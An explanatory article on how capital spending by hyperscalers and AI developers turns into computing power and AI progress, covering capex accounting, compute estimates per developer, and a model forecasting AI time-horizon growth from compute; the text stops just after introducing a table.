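# How Capital Spending on AI Computing and Robots Affects the Pace of AI Development

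## How money becomes AI progress

Companies train and run modern AI systems in data centres, which hold many thousands of specialised chips and the power supply, cooling and cabling they need. The money spent on building and equipping data centres is capital expenditure, or capex, which covers long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and machines but not running costs such as wages and electricity. Capex by the largest cloud companies is expected to reach about $750 billion in 2026, roughly eight times its 2020 level, and the companies attribute the recent growth to AI.

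Someone who reads that a company will spend another $50 billion on data centres has to judge how much the money will speed up AI progress, whether the spending will be profitable, and how far to trust the people who spend or raise the money when they say how soon powerful AI will arrive. The answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Investors could lose most of their money on chips that produced far better models, and an executive with shares to sell could still be right about when powerful AI will arrive.

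### What the money buys, and who pays

Chips are the largest item. AI chips do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, and companies mount them in servers together with memory. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, expects processors and servers to make up about 60% of the big cloud companies' capex in 2026, up from about 43% in 2022. The rest goes on networking and storage equipment, land, buildings and other data centre infrastructure. These assets have very different useful lives. Alphabet, Google's parent company, assumes six years for its servers and seven to forty for its data centres, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the big companies' spending.

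Most of the spending comes from the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies. These are Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, and many counts include Oracle as a fifth. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI, found that these five owned 71% of the AI computing capacity it tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier developers, often rent their computing hardware. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab are part of hyperscalers, but OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that the company warned in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that its three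 main cloud suppliers also compete with it and could put their own needs first. Developers record rent as a running cost, while the hardware's owners record the chips as capex, so a total that includes both counts the same chips twice.

Further up the supply chain, chip manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC pay for the factories that make the chips. Robot makers pay for production lines, but these add little computing power. If spending on them speeds up AI, it does so in other ways, such as through data about the physical world or cheaper physical work.

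Hyperscaler capex is therefore an imperfect stand-in for AI investment. Economists at Goldman Sachs, who also counted other listed companies and the main private ones, projected about $1 trillion of AI-related investment worldwide in 2026, about $200 billion more than the usual hyperscaler forecast. But hyperscalers report their capex every quarter, and the figures go back years.

### Yearly spending since 2020

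The series below comes from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The 2026 figure is a consensus estimate.

| Year | Hyperscaler capex ($ billion) | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 | |
| 2021 | 131 | +35% |
| 2022 | 159 | +21% |
| 2023 | 154 | −3% |
| 2024 | 241 | +56% |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% |
| 2026 (estimate) | 777 | +87% |

The dip in 2023 came despite OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, raised its capex by 45% that year. Meta and Amazon's cloud division cut theirs while they changed plans, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. Spending surged afterwards. The five hyperscalers' share of all capex by companies in the S&P 500 share index rose from 13% in 2020 to 30% in 2025, according to S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026).

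Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* puts the five companies' 2025 capex at nearly half a trillion dollars, well above Vanguard's $416 billion. Differences in definition can easily produce a gap that large. Some companies include finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like purchases) and some leave them out, so Epoch AI used regulatory filings to add new finance leases to cash spending for all five. By that measure, capex grew 72% a year from mid-2023 to the end of 2025. No company discloses exactly how much of its capex goes to AI. Amazon's total, for instance, also covers warehouses and delivery trucks, and close to $40 billion of its 2025 capex was unrelated to its cloud business.

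### Compute and the words for measuring it

AI developers want all this for the compute, meaning computing power, that it provides. People use the word for both a stock of working chips and the number of operations those chips perform, so a company can own compute and can also use it up on a project. Operations are counted in FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 1.5 by 2.3. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, can perform nearly a thousand trillion FLOPs a second at a precision common in training.

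Analysts measure stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, because a data centre may hold several kinds of chip. A chip with twice the peak speed of an H100 counts as two. The conversion is rough because real workloads always run below peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from about 100,000 two years earlier.

Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute goes into the runs that produce released models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Experimental compute goes into testing research ideas on models that are never released, for example a dozen small models that differ only in how the researchers filtered the data. Inference compute runs finished models, as when ChatGPT answers a question.

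Public discussion of what a model "cost to train" usually covers only the final training run, which is a small part of what developers spend on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. They found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, where final runs took about 23% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual computing operations than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. In 2025, OpenAI's compute was split about evenly between research and inference. Outsiders do not know whether final runs still took a tenth of the research half,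 but if they did, they accounted for roughly 5% of OpenAI's compute spending.

The compute used in final training runs has still risen four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025. Growth at that rate multiplies training compute by roughly one million to ten million over ten years.

Models improve through better methods as well as more compute. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that produce a better model from the same compute, or an equally good model from less. For example, a new training recipe might reach last year's test scores with a third of the FLOP. Effective compute combines both sources of improvement by multiplying training compute by the gain from better methods, so a run with ten times the FLOP and a recipe three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute. One common measure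 of a finished model's abilities is its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

### The chain, and where it can break

With those terms in hand, the route from spending to progress looks like this:

money → orders → construction → working chips → larger training runs and more experiments → better models → revenue → more money

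After a company approves a budget and orders chips, buildings and power, the first possible problem is higher prices. FactSet attributes part of the jump in 2026 spending to more expensive components, especially memory chips, for which demand has exceeded supply. Paying higher prices raises capital spending without adding computing capacity.

Then someone has to build the data centre, connect it to a power supply and get the chips running. Permits, grid connections, contractors and parts can all delay this. Fitzgerald noted that Microsoft cut its expected spending for the year by $5 billion in October 2026 because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The wait is long even without such delays. Google took more than a year to speed up construction noticeably, even though it already had data centres all over the world and an internal "Code Red" over ChatGPT.

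More chips do not always lead to larger training runs, because their owners may use them to serve customers or choose advertisements, or rent them to other companies. A developer may also use its chips for experiments instead of a larger run. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though Epoch AI projected that the company's yearly spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. The largest training runs can also grow faster than the total stock of chips for some years, because a single frontier run takes up only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity, by Epoch AI's 2025 estimate.

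Most of the disagreement is about whether more compute yields better models. Epoch AI argues in *AI in 2030* that compute is the main driver. On this view, better algorithms matter, but the important ones have been general methods that let developers use more compute, and researchers seem to need compute to find them. Data matters too, but developers can increasingly use compute to generate it. Epoch AI concedes that the point about algorithms is a key uncertainty. If researchers can find better methods without large experiments, capabilities could improve faster than the compute trend implies, and capex would explain less of the pace. The argument also leaves open how much compute would be enough for AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a skilled person.

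The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than a hundred experts, is more cautious. It describes developers as "betting" that compute will remain important. It says progress could plausibly slow before 2030 because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate sharply because AI starts to speed up AI research. It also reports that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. This is evidence against the idea that progress simply means ever-larger initial training runs, but it weakens the link between compute and capability much less, because one of the main techniques is to let a model use more compute while it works out an answer.

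Better models have to find paying customers, and a rival can take those customers away with a similar model at a lower price. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, makes the optimistic case. She describes a "flywheel" in which compute produces stronger models, stronger models bring in users, and the revenue pays for more compute. By her figures, OpenAI's compute, measured by the electrical power it draws, grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Compute and revenue grew at similar rates, but the causation could also run mostly the other way, because a company with ten times the business needs far more chips to serve it. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 was used to serve customers. Friar's figures cannot separate the two explanations,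 and OpenAI has a reason to favour hers because it depends on investors.

AI revenue does not have to fund further spending in any given year, because investors and lenders can cover the gap, and they are now covering a good deal of it. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, but Forlini reports that it has committed $542 billion or more to future compute and infrastructure. The hyperscalers used to pay for nearly all their capex out of their own cash flow. According to FactSet, new debt equalled 9% of their capex in the 2024 financial year and 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026. Alphabet also raised almost $85 billion by selling shares in June 2026. AI spending therefore now also depends on the continued confidence of investors and lenders. Epoch AI names a change in investor sentiment as one of the most credible reasons for AI's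 growth to depart from its trend before 2030, along with tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

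## Turning a spending figure into computing power

In October 2026 Alphabet reported $51.4 billion of capex for the third quarter and contracts to buy another $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies in later years. Either figure could be reported as its AI spending. The contracts added no computing power that quarter, and neither did the part of the capex spent on data centres that were still under construction.

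Readers need to know what a spending figure counts before they can convert it into chips. To judge what those chips mean for AI progress, they also need to know who will use them, since much of the world's AI hardware is not used to train or run frontier models.

### What the number counts

Cash capex, the money a company paid out for capital spending during the period, is the best guide to how fast companies are adding computing power now. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The table uses that count, with Microsoft's quarterly figure from Chittum (2026), *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

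| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 | Guidance for 2026, given in January | Guidance for 2026, given in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 140+ (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210 | 640+ | 720–740 |

The four had spent about $515 billion by the end of September, so their guidance implies another $205 to $225 billion in the last three months of the year. Alphabet alone would have to spend $63 to $73 billion, well above its record. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

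In Amazon's row, the $78.7 billion includes finance leases, but the $220 billion of guidance covers only cash capex. Accountants record the full value of a finance lease at the start, although the company pays over several years. The choice of definition matters much less for Alphabet, which added $0.9 billion of assets through finance leases in the first half of 2026, compared with $80.6 billion of capex.

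Not all of the $210 billion went on AI, or even on computers. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's total. At Alphabet, the "vast majority" of capex went on technical infrastructure, with about 65% of that going on servers and networking equipment and the other 35% on data centres. So Alphabet spent at most about $33 billion on computing equipment that quarter.

The larger figures in Alphabet's accounts are commitments. The June figures below come from Alphabet's quarterly filing (2026), and the September figures come from *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), which reports on the next filing.

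| Alphabet's promises ($ billion) | End of June 2026 | End of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments | 707.0 | 924.4 |
| Leases that have not yet started | 85.2 | 130.5 |
| Guarantees for other companies (maximum) | about 51 | 98.5 |

Alphabet's purchase commitments rose by $217 billion in three months, more than four times its capex in that period, but the payments are spread over several years. Most of the June total of $924 billion was for long-term supply agreements, which secure production capacity for servers and other components, and Alphabet expected to complete those by about 2030. If the whole total fell due by the end of 2030, it would come to just under $220 billion a year, only slightly more than Alphabet's capex guidance for 2026. The commitments are good evidence that Alphabet will keep spending at this level. Adding them to its future capex would count money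 twice, because much of that capex will go toward paying for them.

Some of the committed money will never become Alphabet's capex. The total includes video rights and energy contracts, some of which run to 2054 and oblige Alphabet to pay for a minimum amount of energy even if it doesn't use it. It also includes parts for products Alphabet will sell. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet began selling systems built around its TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Chips it buys to resell count as inventory, so they appear as capex only in the buyer's accounts.

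Leases that have not started commit Alphabet to paying rent on buildings, mostly data centres, that it cannot use yet. In the June filing, these leases were due to begin between 2026 and 2031 and last between one and 26 years. Alphabet's chief financial officer gave a larger September figure of $152 billion, but it also included "other obligations".

Alphabet may never pay any of the $98.5 billion in guarantees, because it has promised to cover certain payments on other companies' data centres and power equipment only if those companies default. If the default involves a data centre, Alphabet can take over the lease. The guarantees can still add to the world's computing power by making it easier for builders to borrow, but the construction cost appears in another company's accounts.

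Even cash capex is spent before the chips it pays for are running. At the end of June, Alphabet had $122.8 billion of assets "not yet in service", up from $78.6 billion six months earlier. Most of this was technical infrastructure that it had bought but was still building or assembling. Its assets in service, including offices, had cost $304 billion. Some capex also goes toward maintaining existing systems (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026).

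Joint ventures can make a company's capex understate the cost of the data centres it uses. Meta owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. It has committed to pay its share, about $8 billion, and will rent the buildings once they open in 2028 and 2029. Its partners pay the other $33 billion or so, which Meta's capex would not include. Fitzgerald was unsure whether Meta's capex would include even its own share.

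Multi-year pledges are the loosest category. When OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate in January 2025, they said it would invest $500 billion in US data centres over four years, an average of $125 billion a year, but they had not yet raised most of the money. Some pledges do turn into financed projects. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* later identified nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the project. Debt is much better evidence of future computing power than a pledge, though the chips still have to be bought and installed.

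The same chips can appear in several of these figures. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, and part of the newer Colossus 2. Both belong to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. The chips in Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, had already counted as capex when their owner bought them, so adding Anthropic's rent to SpaceX's capex counts them twice. The deal gave one frontier developer the use of another's chips without adding any computing power, although SpaceX can use the rent to help pay for more.

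Long-term commitments overlap in the same way. If Anthropic commits to renting capacity from Google, and Google commits to buying the chips to provide it, both commitments cover the same machines. Nvidia's sales to Microsoft are also part of Microsoft's capex. For a worldwide total, the safest method is to count each chip once, in the accounts of the company that buys it to use or rent out.

### From dollars to chips

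Growth in spending understates growth in computing power, because chips keep getting better for the price. Hyperscaler capex has been growing by about 70% a year, and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Multiplying the two gives the growth in the amount of new computing power that companies buy each year:

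1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2

So if companies bought one million H100-equivalents last year, they would buy about 2.2 million this year. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, which seems to clash with this result. Most of the apparent conflict comes from comparing a flow with a stock. The flow is the compute that companies add during a year, and the stock is everything they have accumulated:

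stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + compute added − compute retired

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If the stock tripled that year, it started at about 6.7 million, and companies added about 13.3 million. If additions then grew 2.2-fold in 2026, to about 29 million, the stock would reach about 49 million, or 2.5 times its 2025 level. If additions grew 2.2-fold again in 2027, the stock would grow about 2.3-fold. The stock's growth rate approaches that of the additions, but it can stay higher for years if the early additions were large relative to the existing stock. Even if companies added only another 13.3 million in 2026, the stock would still grow by two-thirds.

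The flow of new compute also grew faster in 2025 than the simple formula implies. Epoch AI estimates that newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold, while hyperscaler capex rose by a little over 70%. New compute per dollar of hyperscaler capex therefore rose by nearly 60%, about twice the usual 30%. This is probably partly because companies now spend a larger share of their capex on servers. FactSet's figures for that share imply a boost of roughly 9% a year. New chips also arrive in generations, so the improvement in some years is much larger than the 30% average. Other companies also buy compute, and hyperscaler capex doesn't include their spending.

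Another likely reason is that some companies are replacing Nvidia's chips with their own. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites an estimate that Amazon pays about $4,000 for each Trainium2, a chip of its own design with about two-thirds of an H100's peak speed. That is about $6,000 per H100-equivalent, while an H100 itself sells for more than $20,000. Much of the difference is probably Nvidia's profit margin, since even the newer and more complex B200 costs Nvidia only about $6,000 to make. A company that switches to its own chips can therefore get far more computing power from the same chip budget, even in a year when the technology has barely changed.

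Memory has become more expensive, which could offset some or all of the usual 30% improvement in chips in 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that memory now accounts for 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. Vanguard's consensus forecast has hyperscaler capex growing 87% this year. At that rate, new compute would grow 2.4-fold with the usual improvement in chips, but only 1.9-fold if higher prices cancelled the whole improvement. The early evidence favours the higher figure. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, close to the 2.5-fold growth in the stock that the simple formula predicts.

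Working out how much computing power a single spending announcement will buy requires an absolute figure rather than a growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip. Based on the chip specifications in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a gigawatt of computing equipment provides about 1.2 million H100-equivalents if it consists of GB200s, a recent Nvidia chip, but only about 0.7 million if it consists of H100s. So $50 billion buys about 1.3 gigawatts, or roughly 1.6 million H100-equivalents of recent chips. That falls to perhaps 1.2 million if the 1.3 gigawatts must also power cooling and other equipment. The estimate is precise enough to distinguish a large project from a small one, but not to rank two companies with similar budgets.

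These chip counts are themselves estimates, because most chip companies do not publish their unit sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* works them out from other figures. For Nvidia and AMD, it divides AI chip revenue by estimated prices. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip designer, so *AI Chip Sales* estimates Google's payments from Broadcom's AI revenue and divides them by a modelled price per chip. For Amazon, it starts with two data centres that together hold an estimated 1.3 million Trainium2 chips and assumes that these are about half of the total. For most of its estimates, the top of the range is about twice the bottom.

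Counting H100-equivalents can also badly understate growth in computing capacity for inference. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that developers now use widely for both training and inference. An H100 can do nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about twice its speed at the 16-bit precision common in earlier training. But a chip running an AI agent often spends its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Using an index that accounts for memory and communication, Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year that raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

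### Who uses the compute

The total of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 counts chips sold, some of which were still in boxes or half-built data centres. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used between 20% and 30% of the capacity that was running.

The estimates below, which Epoch AI published in September 2026, also cover the frontier labs inside Google and Meta. The ranges are 90% intervals.

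| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38% of the world's running AI compute if installation takes three months and about half if it takes six. The five hyperscalers own a much larger share, so some of their AI compute is clearly not used for frontier models. Google had about a quarter of the world's total, but it says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Some of the rest runs recommendation systems. By outside estimates, about half of Meta's compute in mid-2025 went to the systems that choose posts and advertisements.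 Some of Meta's capex may therefore improve Instagram without contributing to frontier AI.

OpenAI's figure is the most reliable because the company disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new capacity each year contained the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, with a short delay for installation. It then divides the power among the chip types and adds up their computing power. Growth in power capacity understates growth in computing power because newer chips do more work per watt. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's power capacity rose about ninefold, while its computing power rose about seventeenfold.

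Epoch AI checked the result with a separate calculation based on spending instead of power. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. At typical rental prices, that implies about 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, close to the 1.74 million from the power figures. The estimates for 2024 differed more, with 506,000 from the spending method and 384,000 from the power method. Epoch AI prefers the power method because the spending method requires guessing how fast spending rose within each year.

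Anthropic's number is less certain. It is based mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI is not a neutral source on a rival. That figure would give Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% as much as OpenAI. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's data centre campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Anthropic rented many more chips elsewhere, so a total above one million is plausible.

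OpenAI and Anthropic have been gaining share of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total only tripled in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

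Rental spending is a less reliable guide to computing power than it was a year ago, though. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, and Epoch AI says Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause. If Anthropic had paid that increase on everything it rented, a fourfold rise in spending would have bought only about three times as much computing power. It probably got more than that, since long-term contracts protect customers from price rises.

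Frontier compute can grow faster than global capex would suggest for a while, as the leading developers' share of the world's compute rises. Epoch AI illustrates this by supposing that Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20% of the world's compute and that their compute grows a third faster than the world total. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five, after which they could no longer grow much faster than the industry as a whole.

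### Research or serving customers

OpenAI's split between research and inference was even in 2025, but research took a larger share the year before. Research here includes both experiments and the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI has also compiled figures for three other developers.

| Developer and period | Research compute ($ million) | Inference compute ($ million) | Research share |
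|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 142 | 38 | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 183 | 9 | 95% |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents the two Chinese companies published when they listed on the stock market. The figures for Anthropic are less reliable because they rest on press reports of its finances late in the year, and Epoch AI calculated the inference cost from a reported profit margin.

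Developers with more customers use a smaller share of their compute for research. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so its research share may well have fallen since 2025. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a compute split for 2026 that would settle this.

Denain and Wu still provide the best evidence on how research compute divides between experiments and final runs. Combined with the table, their estimates imply that final runs took roughly 18% of all compute spending at MiniMax and 11% at Z.ai. There is no comparable estimate for Anthropic.

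If all five of the large frontier developers used half their compute for research, as OpenAI did, and a tenth of that half for the final training runs of released models, then about a fifth of the world's running AI compute went to frontier research at the end of 2025, including only about 2% for those final runs. These numbers are rough, but they show why doubling hyperscaler capex need not double the compute used to train the next model. A developer could also double that compute without new capex by running fewer experiments or serving fewer customers.

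### Reading a new announcement

1. **Divide by the number of years.** A pledge of $500 billion over four years is $125 billion a year, and a fair comparison is with what the same companies spent last year.
2. **Find out whether anyone has paid.** Cash capex is the firmest figure, followed by signed purchase contracts and leases. A guarantee may never cost anything. For a pledge, look for named lenders or a signed contract.
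3. **Ask who will own the chips.** If a developer is renting them, the owner's capex already includes them or soon will. If the deal only moves existing chips to a new user, the world's compute has not grown.
4. **Check whether it is new.** Companies often announce projects that their yearly guidance or earlier commitments already cover.
5. **Convert the money into chips.** For a new AI data centre, allow about $38 billion per gigawatt and about one million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, somewhat more with the newest chips. If the announcement gives only gigawatts, check whether they cover the computing equipment or the whole site. Note the opening date too, since capacity that opens in 2029 cannot train a model in 2027.
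6. **Ask what the chips will do.** Unless the owner says otherwise, assume that a good part of a hyperscaler's new capacity will go to cloud customers, advertising and other uses outside frontier AI. Of what reaches a frontier developer, perhaps half will go to research.
7. **Compare it with the growth that was coming anyway.** A $50 billion project adds perhaps 1.2 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. On the trend above, the world would add about 29 million in 2026 alone, so the project would supply around 5% of one year's expected additions. It raises the forecast only if the trend did not already depend on projects like it.

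## Estimating how much more compute speeds up AI

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a way to calculate how much sooner a project's added chips will bring better AI models. In the paper's model, AI capability grows in proportion to compute, so if compute grows half as fast, capability does too. The model fits the long-run trend up to 2025 well. But capability now grows about twice as fast as that trend, and compute growth has not risen to match, so the model accounts for only about half of the current pace.

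### How the model works

Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by time horizon, using data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the people it times are new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, and that the tasks have clear goals a computer can score. A model with a one-month time horizon could therefore still fail at much of what an experienced employee does in a month.

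This section measures growth in doublings per year. Fourfold annual growth is two doublings a year and twofold growth is one, so a fall from fourfold to twofold halves the growth rate. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, or 1.7 times a year.

The model has two equations. One links the time horizon to effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. F is whatever rule turns effective compute into a time horizon. The other equation covers how fast algorithms improve:

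dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the improvement in A per unit of time, ∝ means "is proportional to", and E is experimental compute. The exponent λ sets how much adding experimental compute helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Economists use the same equation for technological progress in general, usually with researchers in place of E.

The result follows in four steps.

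1. Suppose that each doubling of effective compute always adds the same number of doublings to the time horizon, and call that number γ. Effective compute grows through both better algorithms and more training compute, so: growth of Y = γ × (growth of A + growth of C).
2. Divide the second equation by A to get the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If algorithms improve slowly while experimental compute grows fast, this fraction rises and algorithmic progress speeds up. If algorithms improve too fast, ideas become harder to find more quickly than compute grows, and progress slows down.
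3. The growth rate therefore settles where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast: growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that most of this adjustment takes only months, because compute is growing so quickly.
4. If training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate as total research compute, the pieces combine into: growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute.

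Since γ, λ and β are fixed numbers, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and use an outside estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With those numbers, each doubling of research compute adds 0.45 × 1.95 ≈ 0.88 doublings to the time horizon. Fourfold yearly growth in compute then gives about 1.8 doublings a year, or one every 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR measured. The match is encouraging, but it is only a rough check because the 0.95 comes from a version of the model that includes researchers as well as compute.

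### What the model assumes

The most important assumption is that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, so hiring twice as many researchers or giving them AI assistants does not speed it up. The assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster without additional chips.

Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version with both compute and labour as inputs, in which labour has about two-thirds of the weight and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small partly because labour is treated as a headcount that grows slowly. If AI systems also do research, labour can grow far faster than any company can hire.

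The model also depends on several other assumptions:

- The value of γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer this from the past. If time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, then γ must have been steady too. Nothing guarantees that it stays so.
- Developers keep dividing research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions.
- New compute has an immediate effect. In practice developers need months to train a model and release it.
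- Only training compute and algorithms matter. Letting a finished model use more compute on each answer can also extend its time horizon, and the model has no separate term for that.

The claim that compute caused time horizons to grow comes from the equations. The historical data alone could not establish it, because compute, research staff and time horizons all grew smoothly over the same years and would be correlated whatever the cause.

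### Testing it on two families of models

Part of the model can be tested. If γ is constant, AI models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. AI models that share a better set of algorithms should fall on a higher line with the same slope.

Whitfill and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 3.1 with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families that each contain models of different sizes built with nearly the same methods. They tested the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and estimated Qwen's time horizons from its scores on other benchmarks. They then fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The shared slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation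 (R² = 0.906).

The line levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which made its use of compute more efficient at some sizes than others. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by calculating the least compute each model would have needed with the best balance of size and data. This raised the R² to 0.949, but a curve that bends downward still fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972.

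The straight line held reasonably well over a ten-thousandfold range of compute, which is good evidence that more training compute reliably extends time horizons. But the 30 points come from two model families, and the same few models appear on several benchmarks, so there are fewer than 30 independent observations. The test also covers only the first equation. It doesn't test whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, which is the part of the model most open to dispute.

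### The forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

The model forecasts growth in time horizons by dividing their past growth by past growth in compute, then multiplying the result by expected growth in compute. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which *The Information* reported, and assumed that hardware would keep improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028, then more slowly.

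Models would reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2029 if the old trend continued, but in 2033 with the slowdown. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth needed to reach them happens during the slowdown.

The delays are longer if γ declines with scale, and the bend in the data is weak evidence that it does. In that case, even the ability to do one-week tasks at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

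### Time horizons now grow twice as fast

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The best public models have a time horizon of 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. At this pace they would reach a month in the autumn of 2027, well before 2029, the date Whitfill and colleagues calculated assuming no slowdown in compute.

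The trend had already steepened before 2026. The doubling times below come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which recalculated METR's estimates with a larger set of tasks.

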